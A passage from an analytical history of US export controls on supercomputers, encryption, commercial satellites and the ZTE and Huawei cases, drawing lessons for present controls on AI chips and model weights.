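### GAO's criticism and the administration's answer

The act required each report to Congress to cover three subjects: the availability of comparable computers abroad, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on US security. GAO judged every report it reviewed from 1999 to 2006 inadequate. The August 2000 report covered 22 of the 172 known military applications that ran on computers up to the new limit. Officials justified raising the limit by calling machines "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but GAO's Harold Johnson told a Senate committee that no law or regulation defined either term (Johnson 2000, *Export Controls*).

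The omissions involved important military uses. American engineers designed the Joint Strike Fighter on computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS. A 1995 Stanford University study by Seymour Goodman and colleagues, which the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned, identified applications at 20,000 MTOPS and above whose spread the government should strictly control. The civilian limit reached that level in February 2000. A 2001 Energy Department study concluded that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers. By 2002, computers below the limit met 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs.

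Commerce replied that it had reviewed the question thoroughly and that clustering had made the old limits less effective. It quoted GAO's finding from 2000 that the system didn't work, and noted that most Wassenaar members wanted to remove computers from the list. The State Department acknowledged gaps in the analysis but defended the conclusion. It argued that weapons designers could do nearly all their work on uncontrolled machines, though slightly more slowly, and that the US nuclear laboratories were themselves moving to clusters. GAO answered that clusters took time and effort, and that a higher limit spared China and Russia that work.

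GAO was right to criticize the January 2002 increase, which relied on a market forecast that had proved wrong by May. Its case against the earlier increases is weaker, because in 1999 it had accepted that faster processors and components were widely on sale, and it never showed that a lower limit would have kept much computing power from China. The government could not answer that question because it did not systematically collect information on how other countries used these machines. The lack of information also makes it impossible to say how much the controls delayed Chinese or Russian weapons work.

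The United States had been CoCom's strictest member, but it was the first to loosen its limits on computers. When it raised its limit in 2002, other Wassenaar members were still at 28,000 MTOPS, and State Department officials worried that acting alone would make later agreements harder to reach. The other members agreed to 190,000 that December, and BIS changed its basic control level to match a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

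### The new measure of 2006

By 2000 GAO, government computer experts and the industry considered MTOPS outdated. The measure depended heavily on a chip's clock speed and handled new designs and clusters poorly. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed on a replacement, adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second). The new measure counts additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits and gives more weight to the vector processors used in specialized supercomputers. BIS adopted it in April 2006, with a limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops for tier 3.

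The change also loosened the control. Since 2002 Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006) points out that 28 of them would have needed neither a license nor conditions under the new limit. Officials had relied partly on a public ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers, and GAO could not reconstruct how they derived the 0.75 limit from the data. Defense replied that listing every military use was impractical because there were so many and the technology changed so quickly. BIS raised the limit again in 2011.

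### How far the comparison with AI chips goes

The limits on AI chips use a different measure, TPP, but share two weaknesses with MTOPS. Chips keep improving, so a fixed limit covers more and more ordinary products unless officials raise it. Buyers can also connect many chips that fall below the limit. Lewis, who helped negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, expects the same outcome. In CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*, he argues that governments struggle to restrict products made in the billions, that older chips can stand in for newer ones, and that the earlier controls encouraged China to build its own industry. He would sell China chips but not the machines for making them.

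His argument about volume fits the processors of 2000 much better than today's AI chips. Intel, AMD and Motorola sold their processors for ordinary desktop computers, through resellers all over the world. Nvidia and a few other companies design most of the leading AI chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Because there are so few companies, Washington can put pressure on them directly, and the foreign direct product rule lets it extend its controls to the factories.

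The clusters that GAO photographed were collections of personal computers, which a university could assemble without anyone abroad noticing. By contrast, companies train the largest AI models on tens of thousands of chips or more, in data centers that can use as much electricity as a city and are visible in satellite images. Smugglers can still hide individual servers, and companies can rent computing power in another country without any chips being shipped. But a Chinese company trying to match such a data center with weaker chips would need a great many of them and the power to run them.

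Demand may matter as much as supply. If the State Department was right in 2002, weapons designers lost little by working below the limit, so keeping it low would have achieved little. AI developers, by contrast, buy as much computing power as they can get. A limit on AI chips could therefore hinder China for longer than the computer limits did, unless officials again raise it to match what companies want to sell next.

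## Encryption software, 1992 to 2000

While presidents were raising the limits on computers, the United States was restricting exports of strong encryption, meaning software or hardware that scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The limit was again a single number, the length of the key. Officials were still defending it in June 1999 but removed it for most buyers in January 2000, although neither Congress nor a final court ruling had forced them to.

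### Why encryption counted as a weapon

Before businesses relied on computers, the main users of encryption were armies, diplomats and spies. CoCom treated encryption as a munition, as did the United States under the Arms Export Control Act, which the State Department administers. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes that law as stricter than the one for dual-use goods. Officials did not have to consider whether similar products were available abroad, and exporters could not ask a court to review a product's classification as a munition. The National Security Agency (NSA), which advised on licenses, intercepts foreign communications and would be able to read fewer of them if better encryption spread abroad.

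According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the State Department generally transferred control of products with 40-bit keys to the Commerce Department from about 1992, whatever algorithm they used. Companies could then export them fairly easily. Stronger products needed the State Department's approval, which it gave mainly for exports to banks and the foreign subsidiaries of US companies.

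Americans could use encryption of any strength within the United States. But most companies did not want to make a separate, weaker version for export, so the export limit also limited the strength of the products Americans bought. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes this effect as deliberate, because the Clinton administration wanted the police to be able to read suspects' messages and used export controls to influence the domestic market indirectly.

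### How key length works

A key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If the cipher has no hidden shortcut, an attacker has to try the keys one by one and will, on average, find the right one halfway through. In January 1996, Blaze, Diffie and colleagues calculated how long this would take at the prices of the time in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had hired them, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

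A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and an attacker has to test about half of them on average. A programmable chip that cost $200 could test 30 million a second, so it would take about five hours to find a key. Two French graduate students had already found a 40-bit key used by Netscape's software in a few days, for free, on their school's idle computers.

Each added bit doubles the work. Going from 40 bits to 56, the length in the US government's own Data Encryption Standard, multiplies it by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so the same chip would need about 38 years. But a richer attacker can divide the search among many chips. Blaze and colleagues estimated that $300,000 spent on custom chips would find a 56-bit key in three hours, and that a $300 million machine would do it in 12 seconds. Even that machine would need nearly two quadrillion years to find a 128-bit key, which has 2⁷² times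 as many possible values as a 56-bit one.

Encrypting data with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than with a 40-bit key, so companies had no technical reason to sell the weaker encryption. It also became easier to break, because the computing power available for a given price doubled about every 18 months, and each doubling offset one bit of key length. Faster chips had pushed ordinary computers over the MTOPS limits, but in encryption they made the products that stayed within the limit useless.

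### From 40 bits to no limit

| In force from | Longest key for ordinary buyers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| About 1992 | 40 bits | State releases the product to Commerce |
| 30 December 1996 | 56 bits | One review, and a plan to develop key recovery |
| 31 December 1998 | 56 bits | One review; longer keys for banks, insurers, health care and online merchants in many countries |
| 14 January 2000 | None | One review, and reports on some sales |

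The administration was willing to allow strong encryption if someone kept a spare key that the government could obtain, an arrangement called key escrow and later key recovery. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for government telephones, with two government agencies each holding part of the key. It hoped companies would adopt the chip too, but they objected to the government holding the keys.

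Officials then offered looser export rules in exchange for key recovery. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Companies could export products with key recovery at any key length. For two years, they could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they submitted a plan for developing products that had it. Commerce would check their progress every six months.

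After the transfer to Commerce, encryption companies still had fewer rights than other dual-use exporters. President Clinton's order, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (White House, 1996), made the rules on foreign availability inapplicable to encryption products and gave the Justice Department a vote on licenses. Clinton determined that exports could do harm even if foreigners could buy comparable products elsewhere, and that the evidence was too secret to argue over in court.

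More than 60 companies submitted plans for key recovery, but it made American products harder to sell. Foreign governments and competitors told customers that all US encryption had a back door for Washington. In 1998 the Commerce Secretary, William Daley, said the policy was right but its implementation had failed. That September the administration stopped requiring key recovery for exports of 56-bit products, but kept its ban on exports to seven countries it accused of supporting terrorism.

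In December 1998 the Clinton administration persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to close a loophole that had let them export mass-market encryption of any strength without review. On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that American companies would be able to sell encryption products of any key length to nearly everyone. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let exporters ship to non-government buyers 30 days after submitting a product for review, unless the bureau told them otherwise. Retail products could go to governments as well. In October 2000 the bureau dropped the waiting period for exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

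The 40-bit limit had lasted more than four years, the exchange for key recovery two, and the 1998 rules just over one.

### Why the administration gave way

The availability of foreign encryption was the most common argument against the controls. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States in June 1999, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 used strong ciphers such as Triple DES, which applies the government's standard cipher three times with different keys. The researchers, most of them at George Washington University, posted requests for information to online forums and read trade magazines and buyers' guides, but found most of the new products by searching the web. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry lobby, funded part of the work, and two of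 the five authors worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software.

The survey shows that a determined buyer could find strong encryption abroad, but it does not show how many people used it. The NSA's deputy director, Barbara McNamara, told senators that foreign products were often less secure, less widely used and harder to use than their reputation suggested. A 1996 joint study by Commerce and the NSA found that US software still dominated world markets. The controls probably did little to stop people who went looking for strong encryption, while keeping it out of the popular programs that everyone else used.

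Estimates of lost sales are weaker evidence. A 1998 forecast that the US economy would lose $35 billion to $96 billion by 2002 included indirect effects on the whole economy. The best example of a lost market is Brokat, a German company that won half of Europe's Internet banking market by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape or Microsoft browsers. Writing for CEPA, James Lewis, who was the Commerce Department's contact for the 1996 and 2000 rules, argues that foreign companies were displacing American ones until the controls ended, and that American companies then came to dominate Internet software. If he is right, American companies lost ground under the controls but recovered quickly.

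In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, broke a 56-bit key for less than $250,000. Despite the embarrassment, the administration chose 56 bits as the general export limit two months later. The demonstration probably mattered more to foreign customers, who now knew that a small nonprofit could break the strongest encryption most of them could buy from the United States.

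The most serious legal challenge came from Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish the human-readable source code of an encryption program he had written. The rules treated posting the code online as an export, and Bernstein argued that requiring a license to publish it violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. The government answered that it controlled software because of what it did, not what it expressed. The rules did not cover the same code in a printed book, and in 1998 Network Associates used this gap to have a Swiss company develop a version of Pretty Good Privacy, a 128-bit encryption program, from a published book.

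A federal appeals court in California sided with Bernstein in May 1999, but the Justice Department said the next month that the rules remained in full effect, even for his own program. That September, two weeks after the White House announced the new policy, the court withdrew its ruling to rehear the case. The lawsuit therefore did not force the policy reversal, and courts elsewhere had disagreed about whether code was speech. But the lawsuit may well have influenced the treatment of source code in the January 2000 rule, which let people post freely available code online if they told the bureau where to find it.

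In the House, 257 members sponsored a bill to relax the controls, well over half the chamber but short of the 290 votes needed to override the veto Clinton had threatened. Five committees had produced five conflicting versions, two of which would have strengthened the President's powers. At a June 1999 hearing, Senator John Kerry said he had changed his mind and no longer thought the United States could control the market alone (Senate Commerce Committee, *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade*, 2002). In *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, journalist Declan McCullagh (1999) doubted that the bills explained the reversal, since opponents could have blocked them in the Senate. He wondered whether Vice President Gore's presidential campaign was the reason, but noted that technology executives cared more about other issues.

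The bills still gave the agencies a reason to act. A statute might have ended their power to review products before export and collect reports afterwards, while a rule they wrote themselves could preserve both. Officials already knew about foreign competition and weak keys in 1998, when they kept the limits. By September 1999 they had largely given up on key recovery, their alternative to banning strong encryption, and faced a House majority that wanted to take the decision away from them. These two changes probably influenced the timing most.

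### What the agencies argued and what they got

At the June hearing McNamara said that much of the world's communication was still unencrypted, and warned that intelligence the NSA provided could quickly become unavailable if encryption spread. James Robinson of the Justice Department said that wiretaps would be worthless if they recorded only noise. He cited a child pornography ring that had encrypted thousands of images, and a Northern Irish terrorist group whose seized files the British authorities had read only after considerable effort.

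Three months later both departments supported the new policy. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), John Hamre, the deputy defense secretary, said that the Defense Department had written the first draft. The department had kept a technical review of each product and reports on where strong products went, which he said would help the government develop tools for reading encrypted messages. Companies still needed a license to sell specialized products to foreign governments because, Hamre said, "we insisted on it."

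Law enforcement got less. The administration proposed a bill that would authorize $80 million over four years for an FBI technical center to help police deal with encryption, and let prosecutors keep decryption methods secret in court. The administration dropped an earlier proposal for warrants to search for decryption keys without telling the suspect at the time. Attorney General Janet Reno acknowledged that the bill gave the police no new authority to obtain evidence, and that the new export policy would lead more criminals and terrorists to use encryption. No member introduced the bill before that Congress ended.

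Reno seems to have found the change awkward. She said the announcement "substantially relaxes export controls", then answered "No" when a reporter asked whether she considered it a relaxation.

### Weak settings that outlived the rule

Web browsers and servers agree on an encryption method at the start of each connection. To comply with the old limits, companies had built "export-grade" options into their software, including 512-bit public keys for exchanging the secret key that protects the data. Mathematical shortcuts make 512 bits weak for a public key, even though 128 bits is strong for an ordinary cipher. Many programs kept the export-grade options after January 2000, partly to stay compatible with older software.

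Researchers disclosed two attacks in 2015, FREAK in March and Logjam in May. In each, an attacker between a browser and a server altered their opening messages so that the connection used a 512-bit export-grade key, even though both sides supported much stronger ones. By then attackers could break a key of that length with rented or university computers. This exposed people the controls had never targeted, including Americans, to eavesdropping fifteen years after the government had dropped the requirement.

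### Copying a program and making a chip

Anyone who obtains an encryption program can make a million identical copies at almost no cost and run them on ordinary computers. A smuggled AI chip can't be copied this way, because China would need advanced factories and the machines to equip them to make more. Chip controls can therefore raise a target's costs even when they leak, whereas a single leak of a good encryption program could permanently end the restricting country's advantage.

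This difference also affects how easily a government can reverse a decision to loosen controls. Legally, Commerce could have restored the encryption limit with another rule, but strong programs were already on computers all over the world. But a government that allows chip sales for a year and then stops them still limits how many chips the other side can add. AI model weights, which the AI Diffusion Rule also covered, are a closer parallel to encryption because they are files, and no later rule can recall the copies once someone has posted them online.

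## Commercial satellites, 1996 to 2014

In late 1996, the Clinton administration moved export controls on both encryption and commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Encryption stayed with Commerce, but because of a scandal, Congress passed a statute in 1998 ordering satellites back onto the munitions list. It did not repeal that order until January 2013.

### American satellites on Chinese rockets

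The Reagan administration agreed in 1988 to let China launch American satellites. After the 1989 crackdown at Tiananmen Square, sanctions barred these launches and munitions exports to China unless the President granted a waiver in the national interest. According to *China*, a Congressional Research Service chronology, Presidents Bush and Clinton issued 13 waivers for 20 satellite projects between December 1989 and February 1998.

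American officials worried more about the rockets than the satellites, because China's Long March rockets shared boosters with its long-range missiles. The CIA compared 11 categories of technology in space rockets and ballistic missiles, and found that six were the same, four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles. An American engineer who made a Chinese launch more reliable might therefore also help improve Chinese missiles.

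The Commerce Department already licensed some satellites before 1996, and in November of that year it took over licensing for commercial satellites generally. The change made it easier for companies to work with foreign staff and customers. Exporters still needed a presidential waiver for each Chinese launch.

### The crash and the scandal

On 15 February 1996 a Long March rocket tipped over just after liftoff and crashed into a hillside, destroying Intelsat 708, a communications satellite from the American company Loral. Insurers would not cover more launches until outsiders had reviewed the Chinese investigation, so the Chinese launch company asked a Loral executive to lead a review committee. Engineers from Loral and its rival Hughes served on it with several European and retired experts. The committee met Chinese engineers in Palo Alto and Beijing that spring, and no US official monitored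 the talks.

Chinese investigators had blamed a broken wire in one part of the rocket's guidance unit. The committee thought this did not explain the flight data, and suggested two other places where the fault might be. Chinese engineers tested all three possibilities and found the fault in one of the places the committee had suggested.

Loral had sent the committee's report to China without a license. A Defense Department analyst read about it in a trade newspaper that May, and Loral made a formal disclosure the next month. The company maintained that the committee had only agreed with the Chinese findings and had passed on no significant technology. This account is hard to reconcile with the change in the Chinese diagnosis.

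Hughes had also given China a failure analysis after a Chinese rocket destroyed one of its satellites in January 1995. A single Commerce licensing officer approved the release without consulting the State or Defense Departments. The Defense Department later concluded that Hughes had pointed out serious flaws in how Chinese engineers modeled the forces on the rocket's nose cone.

The second crash came nine months before the 1996 transfer to Commerce, which several members of Congress blamed for these breaches (Hoffner 2020, *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*). The critics had a better case against Commerce's earlier role. Defense monitored launches only under State Department licenses, so it did not monitor three launches of Hughes satellites licensed by Commerce in 1995 and 1996. It did not require monitoring for Commerce licenses until after late 1996.

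The affair became a scandal in April 1998, when the New York Times reported a criminal investigation of both companies. Two months earlier, Clinton had waived the sanctions for another Loral satellite, although the Justice Department had warned that this could damage a prosecution. Loral's chairman had been the largest individual donor to the Democratic Party in 1996. Justice Department investigators reportedly found no evidence that he had corruptly influenced the waiver.

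In June 1998 the House voted 409 to 10 to create a select committee under the Republican Christopher Cox. The committee's Cox report came too late to cause the change in the law. Clinton signed the new statute on 17 October, and the committee approved its classified report in December and published a declassified version in May 1999. Congress had acted on press reports and about twenty hearings held in less than five months.

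The Cox committee concluded that Loral and Hughes had broken export law and made Chinese rockets more reliable. It also concluded that China had stolen American nuclear weapons secrets, a much more serious charge that had little to do with satellites. It rejected an allegation that Motorola had helped China design a device for releasing several satellites from one rocket, a device some feared China could adapt for multiple warheads.

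There was less evidence of military damage. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no sign of American technology in the long-range missiles China had already deployed, and thought that help from other countries had probably mattered more. It still concluded that the information could improve China's future missiles. Admiral Joseph Prueher, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, said that any transfers had improved the missiles "only incrementally". After failures in 1992, 1995 and 1996, China reported 27 successful launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002. American advice probably contributed to this, but nobody has shown how much.

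### A statute without a waiver

In the defense authorization act for fiscal 1999 (Public Law 105-261), Congress moved all satellites and related items from the Commerce list to the munitions list, effective 15 March 1999. The provision had no expiry date or waiver and, unlike the 1997 computer statute, gave presidents no way to loosen the control, however old or common a satellite became.

Other sections dealt more directly with the 1996 crash. Companies now needed a State Department license to take part in any investigation of a failed foreign launch of an American satellite. Defense Department officials had to monitor foreign launches at the exporter's expense, except in NATO and other major allied countries.

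The House had voted 364 to 54 to ban satellite exports to China. The negotiators who settled the final text dropped the ban but kept the transfer of satellites to the munitions list, which applied to exports to every country. The law, prompted by a scandal about China, therefore also restricted sales to Britain and Japan.

In his *Statement on Signing the Strom Thurmond National Defense Authorization Act* (1998), Clinton said he was "strongly opposed" to the transfer and urged Congress to halt it before March. But the transfer was one provision in an act that authorized a year of defense spending, and he signed the act. He could only tell the agencies to process satellite licenses quickly and predictably.

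Congress had reacted in much the same way to the Toshiba-Kongsberg sale, though the import ban it imposed then had a time limit. Such scandals give Congress a reason to take a decision away from officials, and they make opposition look like indifference to national security. The 2026 hearings on Nvidia could have a similar effect on chip export policy.

The State Department, rather than a court, penalized the companies years later. Lockheed Martin settled for $13 million in 2000 over its assessment of a Chinese satellite motor. Loral settled for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003. About $23 million of the $65 million total was for the companies' own compliance programs. The Justice Department dropped its criminal investigations of Loral and Hughes.

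### What happened to American manufacturers

American companies lost orders soon after the law took effect. They won 75% of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, from 1995 to 1999, but 38% in the first seven months of 2000, according to Via Satellite (2000). The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000) cited a trade association's figures showing that the American share of the whole market fell from 75% to 45% in nearly two years.

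The longest series, which Hoffner takes from the Satellite Industry Association, measures manufacturing revenue instead of contracts and starts lower. It shows the American share falling from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. The Space Review put the average share at 83% before the change and 50% after it, while Breaking Defense cited a fall from about 70% to less than 30% by 2008.

Estimates of lost sales vary too. Space companies surveyed for a 2007 study led by the Air Force Research Laboratory attributed $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 to licensing problems. The Aerospace Industries Association, which was lobbying for repeal, put the loss at $21 billion from 1999 to 2009, as SpaceWar reported. That is about three times as much per year. Even the lower figure may be too high, because the surveyed companies also had an interest in looser rules.

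### "ITAR-free" satellites

The State Department administers the munitions list through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Under these rules, an American part remained a munition after a European company built it into a satellite, and the company needed American permission to send the satellite to another country. A cheap connector could hold up the sale of a whole satellite. Customers who were Chinese or wanted a low-cost Chinese launch had a strong reason to avoid American parts.

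The French company Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002, and China launched the first one in April 2005. James Lewis argues in his CEPA essay that Europe also subsidized its own component makers to replace American ones. In a Commerce Department survey that Hoffner cites, 223 companies, about a fifth of respondents, said US rules had encouraged foreign companies to offer ITAR-free products.

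ITAR-free satellites were less successful than their reputation implied. By 2013 Thales Alenia Space, Alcatel's successor, had stopped selling them. A State Department investigation found that its most profitable ITAR-free model had contained American parts all along, because American suppliers had neglected to get licenses. Hoffner uses this to argue that ITAR-free satellites did much less harm to American companies than campaigners for reform suggested.

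### Other causes of the decline

The strongest evidence for Hoffner's view is that American companies recovered before the rules changed. Their share of revenue was back near its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, the highest in the series, while satellites were still on the munitions list. Hoffner also points to the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reports that the State Department had blamed regulation, but also foreign competition and technical faults in American satellites.

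Hoffner adds that the usual comparison is misleading because the association records revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order. Much of the 1996–1998 revenue therefore came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when the State Department still controlled most of them. This is a fair objection to treating 1996–1998 as a period of loose controls.

The same delay also supports the case against the statute, because revenue from 2002 to 2005 came largely from orders placed around 1999 to 2002, just after satellites returned to the munitions list. Contracts also fell in early 2000, before the 2001 recession. The law probably lost American companies a significant number of orders in its first years, when foreign customers were least sure of getting licenses. The recovery suggests that the damage was temporary for the large manufacturers, which weakens Lewis's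 claim, published by CSIS, that American companies lost market share permanently. The recovery is weaker evidence about small parts suppliers, some of which, according to Lewis, left the business.

### How Congress came to repeal it

President Obama ordered a review of export controls in August 2009, and Congress asked the Departments of Defense and State to assess the risks of taking satellites off the munitions list. *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012), their final report, found that most communications satellites, and less capable satellites for photographing the Earth, were not critical to national security. Other countries could supply similar ones. The United States was the only spacefaring country that treated all commercial satellites as munitions, and satellites were the only dual-use items that a statute required it to treat that way.

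Licensing figures showed that the general control was achieving little. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 license applications to send satellite parts to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7% without conditions and 4% with conditions, and denied or returned the other 0.3%. The Defense and State Departments asked Congress to give the President back the power to decide how to control satellites. They also proposed a presumption of denial for exports to China.

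The departments wanted Commerce to keep controlling the satellites because even ordinary ones could give a country with little experience in space its first military communications or imaging. Mike Turner, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on strategic forces, objected to what he called a request for "blanket authority" to relax the controls (*Turner Statement on Release of 1248 Report*, 2012).

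Congress agreed that December, again in a defense authorization act. The whole act passed 315 to 107 in the House and 81 to 14 in the Senate, according to PolitiFact's *At last moment, Senate, House approve bill changing regulations*, and Obama signed it on 2 January 2013. The act, *H. R. 4310*, removed the requirement to treat satellites as munitions, but the President could reclassify them only after determining that doing so was in the interest of national security.

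The agencies needed almost two more years. In May 2014 the State Department (2014) narrowed its list of controlled spacecraft, and Commerce created a new category for those removed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) took effect in June for radiation-hardened chips and in November for most other items. The statute had lasted a little over 14 years, and satellites had spent more than 15 on the munitions list.

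### The China ban

The 2013 act that loosened the general control also made the restrictions on China explicit. It banned exports of the newly released satellites and parts to China, North Korea and countries the State Department listed as sponsors of terrorism. It also banned launches from those countries or on their rockets. The President could waive the ban case by case, but had to find that a waiver was in the national interest and give Congress 30 days' notice.

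Commerce applied the ban to satellites made in other countries too. A foreign company could normally use up to 25% controlled American content in a satellite and sell it abroad without a US license, but Commerce set the allowance at zero for China. When one commenter asked for the usual 25%, Commerce replied that the act required zero and that the department would have chosen zero anyway. A former Commerce official told the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, that the result was "effectively a complete embargo". China's Commerce Ministry said it was "deeply disappointed and dissatisfied" with its exclusion, Inside Defense reported.

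The ban on China made the wider loosening possible. In 2010 an executive at the space company Bigelow Aerospace said reformers would have to "completely take China off the table", and Kevin Wolf, who ran the reform at the Commerce Department, later described the embargo as one of the legal conditions Congress had set for it. The general control burdened American manufacturers and their European customers, even though the government approved nearly all their applications. The ban on China had fewer opponents, and it applied to the country whose rockets had caused the scandal.

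It is unclear how much the ban slowed China. China launched its first test satellite for a navigation system in 2000, and Lewis says it kept developing the Long March rocket. He adds that the earlier launches had let dozens of American experts inspect Chinese rockets, and that the United States lost this source of intelligence when the launches ended.

The ban on China held even though the law still let presidents waive it for individual sales. Presidents had used a similar national-interest waiver 13 times before the scandal broke, but the Congressional Research Service recorded no further waivers in the five years to October 2003. Approving a sale was much riskier politically after 1998, and from 2001 sanctions over Chinese missile sales also blocked satellite exports. In 2020 Hoffner found that American space companies still could not do business in China.

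## ZTE and Huawei, 2018 to 2024

The controls on computers, encryption and satellites applied to types of goods. The Trump administration instead restricted sales to two Chinese makers of phones and telecommunications equipment, ZTE in April 2018 and Huawei in May 2019. ZTE could buy from its American suppliers again within three months, but Huawei was still under restrictions at the end of 2024.

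### The order against ZTE

ZTE was China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment and the fourth-largest seller of smartphones in the United States. For years it had supplied Iran with networks containing American equipment, and it had made hundreds of illegal shipments to North Korea. In March 2017 it admitted 380 violations and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, of which it paid $892 million. BIS also banned ZTE from access to US exports for seven years, but suspended the ban as long as ZTE kept to the settlement.

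ZTE had told BIS that it was disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. In March 2018, after BIS asked for proof, ZTE admitted that two of its letters on the subject were false. It had instead paid the employees full bonuses, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018). BIS activated the ban on 15 April.

The ban was a denial order, which is harsher than a place on the Entity List. Companies can apply for licenses to supply a listed firm, but a denial order bars anyone from taking part in an export transaction with the firm. This one covered even off-the-shelf parts and commercial software, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE*.

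American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30% of the components in ZTE's products, according to JD Supra. That share understates ZTE's dependence, because a phone can't ship without its processor. ZTE's phones ran on Qualcomm chips and Google's Android system, and its fiber-optic networks also needed American parts. Its stocks of parts soon ran out. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, ZTE told investors in Hong Kong that its main operations had ceased (*Inside Information Announcement*, 2018). The company still had enough cash but could no longer buy the parts it needed.

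### Trump's intervention

Commerce had described the order as "unrelated to any ongoing trade-related actions", but within a month the White House had connected it to trade. John Bolton, then national security adviser, wrote in his memoir that President Xi Jinping raised ZTE in a phone call with President Trump on 8 May. According to Zheng, in *John Bolton book reveals ‘Xi Jinping’s personal appeals to Donald Trump’*, Trump said he had told the Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, to work something out, and Xi replied that he would owe Trump a favor. On 13 May Trump tweeted that he and Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast", because too many people in China had lost their jobs.

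Bolton wrote as a critic of Trump, but Trump's own statements support Bolton on the main point. On 16 May Trump (2018) tweeted that nothing had happened with ZTE "except as it pertains to the larger trade deal".

China had ways to apply pressure. It had held up the approval Qualcomm needed to buy the chipmaker NXP, and it offered to restart the review once Trump softened. It also refused further trade talks until Washington eased the ban, according to a Reuters report cited by Lawfare. Analysts quoted by the Los Angeles Times pointed to American farmers, who were having trouble selling to China, and to Trump's need for Chinese help before his June meeting with North Korea's leader. Trump also said that ZTE bought many parts from American companies.

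Ross announced a new settlement on 7 June. ZTE paid another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke the terms. It replaced its entire board and senior management, and accepted a compliance team chosen by BIS for ten years. BIS also kept the option of imposing a new ten-year ban. "We still retain the power to shut them down again," Ross said in an interview reported in Fortune's *China’s ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018). BIS lifted the original ban on 13 July, 89 days after imposing it.

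The settlement was a severe penalty for lying to the government, and the compliance team gave BIS an unusually close view of ZTE's business. But the settlement did little to address the worry, common in Congress, that China could use ZTE's equipment for spying.

### The Senate's failed attempt to restore the ban

A bipartisan group of senators led by Tom Cotton and Chris Van Hollen added an amendment to the annual defense bill that would have reinstated the ban once the bill became law. The Senate passed the bill 85 to 10 on 18 June, according to Good Morning America's *Senate votes overwhelmingly to reverse White House deal with Chinese telecom ZTE*.

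The House version did not include the ban, and the White House said it would try to remove the Senate's language in negotiations over the final text. It succeeded, and the final bill let ZTE go on buying American parts, though it stopped federal agencies from buying ZTE and Huawei equipment. The Senate passed it 87 to 10. Marco Rubio voted against the annual defense bill for the first time in his career. Van Hollen voted for it but complained of White House pressure and of more than $1.3 million in lobbying by ZTE, according to the South China Morning Post's *Two US lawmakers criticise watered-down Senate bill that allows ZTE to survive*.

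Congress had used a defense bill to overrule President Clinton on satellites in 1998. Clinton faced a Congress controlled by the other party, while in 2018 Trump's own party controlled both chambers. Most senators who wanted the ZTE ban wanted the $716 billion defense bill more, so support for a fight with the President was weaker than the 85 votes in June suggest.

Senators had hoped the bill would overrule Trump on ZTE. The law he signed on 13 August did not, but it included the Export Control Reform Act, which gave presidents permanent authority over export controls.

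### Huawei on the Entity List

Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment. American officials argued that the Chinese government could force it to share data or build secret access into foreign phone networks. Huawei denied this. *Huawei and U.S. Law* (Mulligan and Linebaugh, 2021) found that outside analysts disagreed about the security of Huawei's products. In January 2019 the Justice Department charged Huawei and its chief financial officer with financial fraud.

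On 15 May 2019 the Commerce Department announced that it was adding Huawei and 68 affiliates in 26 countries to the Entity List. It cited Huawei's alleged violations of sanctions on Iran as an example of a wider risk to national security. By August 2020 BIS had listed more than 150 affiliates.

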